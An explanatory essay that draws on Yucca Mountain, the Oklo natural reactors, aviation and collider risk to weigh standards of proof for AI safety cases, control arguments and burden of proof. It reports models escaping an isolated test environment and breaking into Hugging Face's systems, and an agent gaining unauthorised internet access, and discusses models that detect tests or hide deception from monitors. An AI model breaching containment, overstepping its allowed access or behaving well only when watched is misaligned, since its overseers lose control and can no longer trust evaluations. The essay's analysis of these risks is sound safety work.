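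The US rules for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, in eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, describe an imaginary person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, eats like the people of nearby Amargosa Valley and drinks two litres of well water a day. This person's average calculated dose must not exceed 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years, or 1 millisievert a year from then until a million years after disposal. Americans get about 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources.

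The Department of Energy has to show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that there is a "reasonable expectation" of meeting these limits. Under the rules, this standard requires less than absolute proof, because absolute proof is impossible. But the department can't leave out an important quantity just because it is hard to measure, and it has to consider the full range of defensible values.

The rules also require the department to assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they are, and allow it to ignore any event with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of happening in a year. Over a million years, an event just below that cutoff has about a 1% chance of happening. Ignoring changes in society is reasonable when judging how well rock holds waste, but an AI regulator couldn't do the same, because how people use and respond to AI is a large part of the risk.

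Nobody knows whether Yucca Mountain would have met the standard. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the government stopped funding the project before the commission reached a decision.

### The natural reactors at Oklo

In 1972 a worker at a French nuclear plant noticed that some uranium ore contained too little uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Physics World's *Natural nuclear reactor could inspire better ways of storing radioactive waste* describes how this led to the discovery of 16 natural reactors around Oklo in Gabon. Two billion years ago, uranium ore contained about 3.5% uranium-235, much like modern reactor fuel, and water in the rock slowed the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going.

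Oklo is a natural analogue, an existing system that nobody built as a test but that resembles the untestable one in the relevant ways. Its reactors produced the same radioactive elements as a power station and left them in the rock without a container. Geologists can work out where each element went by measuring the stable elements it turned into.

The results differ by element. Plutonium and the rare earths mostly stayed where they formed, while xenon and krypton escaped. *Long-term retention and chemical fractionation of fissionogenic Cs and Tc* reports that nearly all the technetium stayed in the reactor it examined and nearly all the caesium left the fuel. Some caesium did stay, in tiny grains containing ruthenium. According to *Ancient natural fission reactor offers clues* (2018), the grains captured it within about five years of the reactor shutting down and have held it since, despite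 volcanic activity nearby.

These findings apply only to similar rock. Clay kept most water away from the Oklo reactors, and organic matter used up oxygen that would have made the uranium dissolve more easily. Air can get into the rock at Yucca Mountain, so geologists also studied a uranium deposit in more similar conditions at Peña Blanca in Mexico. The Oklo reactors also ran very slowly, over nearly 100,000 years, "like a smouldering fire" in the words of La radioactivité's *Nature at work over the last two billion years*. They can't show how fuel that has run at full power for a few years will behave, or how long a steel container will last.

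Selection is also a problem. Geologists found Oklo because the uranium was still there. If water had carried away the remains of a hundred other natural reactors, nobody would know about them. Oklo shows that rock can hold certain elements for two billion years, but not how often it does.

### Possible analogues for AI

Oklo is useful as an analogue because plutonium has the same chemistry in Gabon as in a repository. An analogue for AI would need an equally dependable similarity. Each of the obvious candidates would need a different similarity.

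One natural analogue is the conduct of people given unchecked power. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783, and Napoleon made himself emperor in 1804. Cases like these would help predict an AI system's conduct if the motives that lead people to seize or surrender power also operate in AI. Some may, since models learn human characters from their training text, but people's desire for status has an evolutionary history that AI doesn't share. The historical record is also a biased sample, because people who end up with great power have usually sought it.

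*Human evolution.* Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people now use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning that a trained AI may want something other than what its training rewarded. The inference holds only if training shapes goals roughly as natural selection does, by favouring certain results without specifying a motive. Reinforcement learning is similar in that respect, but developers can also choose the examples, inspect the network and retrain it. A single case can show that such a mismatch is possible, but not how common it is.

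People have centuries of experience in restraining powerful organisations with audits, courts and elections. That experience would apply to AI systems only if the conditions that make those restraints work were present there too. For example, a general who attempts a coup needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and some may refuse or warn the government, but copies of one AI model may all make the same choice.

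In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. To use this incident as evidence about an AI takeover, researchers would need to know that its cause would also operate when much more was at stake. A model that ignores boundaries to finish a task is worrying, but it may not seek power for its own sake.

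Incidents are probably the best of the four. They involve real AI systems, and researchers can rerun a model under altered conditions to find out why it misbehaved, which geologists can't do with Oklo. They have their own selection problem, though, because people can study only the incidents they notice.

### What 3,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 independent trials and never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this happening would be:

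0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so developers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of trials, provided none of them fail. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

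The limit applies only to conditions like those of the trials, and only if the trials are independent. If the developers wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each 30 times, they may have little more than 100 independent trials, which would raise the limit to about 3%. If the model recognised 90% of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the limit is about 1%. If no trial offered a real opportunity to seize power, the trials set no limit on how often the model would take one.

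Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why even ideal tests are too slow for the most serious risks. Catastrophic failures in an airliner must occur less than about once in a billion flying hours. Testing for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years with one aircraft flying continuously, or more than a century with 1,000.

Aircraft makers make up for the limits of testing by also examining the design. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours is about even. If they were already 95% confident that the design had no faults, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands AI systems well enough to have that confidence in advance. They recommend surrounding an AI system with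 simpler, better-understood systems that can catch its errors. They also suggest that an existential risk might call for a failure rate of around one in a trillion, though they describe all such targets as speculative.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate of a very small risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is the risk if the report's argument is sound. The full risk is:

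P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Here *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose a developer argues that the risk from a model is one in a million. The argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and if it is unsound, the risk is 1%. The full risk is then:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

This is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the original estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change the total.

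A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

Their main example is a natural analogue. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people worried that its collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and that the Moon and stars are still there. One analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in this reasoning. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find that the Earth had survived even if most planets had been destroyed. Correcting for this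 lowered the estimated risk to less than one in a trillion per year, but nobody could have known in advance that the flaw would be harmless.

Physicists have sometimes quoted far smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

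A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. In the example above, if the second also had a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both were unsound would be one in 10,000, and the full risk would fall to about two in a million. The main safety analysis for the LHC took this approach. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that if they didn't, cosmic rays would already have made black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see.

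Arguments about AI models may be harder to keep independent. Suppose two of them both assume that the model didn't recognise its tests, and this assumption has a 0.5% chance of being false. If the risk is 1% when the assumption is false, the overall risk is at least one in 20,000, however good the rest of each argument is.

### Safety cases for AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer lists the outcomes to avoid, justifies its assumptions about how people will use the system, and divides the system into parts. It then argues that neither the parts nor the interactions between them will produce those outcomes. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability. They distinguish four kinds of argument:

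- *Inability*: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- *Control*: it might be able to, but existing safeguards would stop it.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could cause one but wouldn't.
- *Deference*: credible AI advisers judge that it is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the list as systems become more powerful. Inability and control arguments depend mostly on capability, which researchers can measure fairly well. A trustworthiness argument might have to show that a model isn't waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, and they think this will probably require fundamental advances in research. Deference arguments face the same difficulty, because somebody first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

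A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger. Clymer and colleagues therefore want outside experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it.

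These procedures make an unsound argument less likely to survive, but they don't measure how likely it is to be unsound. Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at the theory, the model based on it, and the calculations. Applied to a trustworthiness argument, that might mean being 90% sure that a model's motives stay the same when it gains power, 90% sure that the tests measured those motives, and 99% sure that the graders made no serious mistake. The chance that the whole argument is sound is then:

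0.90 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80

If the risk is 1% when the argument is unsound, the 20% chance that it is unsound adds 0.2% to the total risk, which is already twice the example limit of 0.1%.

### What OpenAI now requires

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

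The guidelines do provide for doubt about a safety case. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. The company must also have a plan to pause every affected run at once if a new finding could invalidate the argument.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, which is a control argument in Clymer and colleagues' terms.

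The premise that isolation works has a poor record. Isolation failed in July and again on 20 September, when a research agent gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but people did not stop the job until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added blocks at two independent layers. Independent layers are a sensible response, but after two failures in three months, it would be optimistic to put the chance that the next control argument is unsound at only 1%.

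### Four possible standards

| Standard | What the developer has to show | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A catastrophe is impossible, given a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings | Nobody has an adequate description |
| Quantified risk below a limit | The probability of catastrophe is below a stated number | The number may leave out doubt about the argument |
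| Reasonable expectation | The whole record convinces a regulator that the system will stay within the limit | It needs processes that people understand well |
| No unexplained anomaly | Every relevant surprise has an explanation | Models often do things nobody can explain, and a deceptive one may show nothing unusual |

A correct proof can still start from a false description, so proof may not be the safest standard. Bloomfield and Rushby regard current proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative.

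A numerical limit is easier to enforce, provided that the risk can be estimated reliably. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023), a philosopher, recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The choice of limit also matters. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths. If companies released 100 systems that each carried an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10%. Clymer and colleagues agree that worse outcomes need lower limits.

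A standard of reasonable expectation still needs a numerical limit. At Yucca Mountain, the dose limits set how much radiation is acceptable, and "reasonable expectation" is how convinced the regulator has to be that doses will stay below them. AI companies' policies often lack such a limit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, requires the company to ensure that the risks of a highly capable model are "sufficiently minimized" before release, which leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it.

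The last standard would have grounded the Newtonian delivery because Newton's laws could not fully explain Mercury's orbit. It might also have saved the crew of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather, because engineers had already found damaged seals after earlier flights. The standard would be unworkable if applied to all of a model's behaviour, but a developer could apply it to breaches of isolation and signs of deception. OpenAI did something like this in September.

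### Whether strict standards forbid everything

When engineers warned that it was too cold to launch *Challenger*, a NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. His objection was reasonable in general, since anyone can imagine some way for almost any action to end in disaster. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. Price adds that estimates of the probability of disaster from AI are not nearly small enough for the manager's objection to apply.

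A strict standard can still have drawbacks. Ord and colleagues argued that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word, but the collider started up in 2008 without waiting for the further work they wanted. Four years later, physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson. Delaying AI could lead to deaths if it would have led to new medicines sooner. A company that waits alone may also lose its lead to a less careful one. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree to show adequate safeguards at each new level of capability, but according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify how to pass the first check.

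Looser standards work well when people can recover from mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby accept learning from failures for many uses of AI, but say it isn't directly applicable to irreversible risks. It therefore makes sense to use a loose standard for an ordinary chatbot and a very strict one for a system that might be able to take over. That would forbid only a small class of systems, but to know which systems belong to it, developers would need capability margins that met the five criteria reviewers set for warheads.

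### Who has to make the case

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go free. Price argues that the burden of proof should also be unequal in other cases where one error is worse than the other. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk is much worse than wrongly worrying about one, so anyone who wants to dismiss it should have to meet the higher standard.

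*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise holds that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, went further when he resigned in 2026, arguing that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (reported in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

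The night before the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof was the wrong way round. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove that launching was unsafe. They had some worrying data but no proof, so the launch went ahead.

The burden of proof matters most when neither side can get decisive evidence, as with a system that might be able to take over. Nobody can safely run the test that would show whether such a system is dangerous, so the developer can go ahead if critics have to prove the danger, but must wait if it has to show that the system is safe.

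Someone also has to enforce the burden of proof. The Department of Energy can't grant itself a licence for Yucca Mountain. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the conditions AI companies set for halting development, but the companies mostly judge for themselves whether those conditions have been met. OpenAI's reviewers can veto a training run, but they are senior managers of the company that wants to carry it out.
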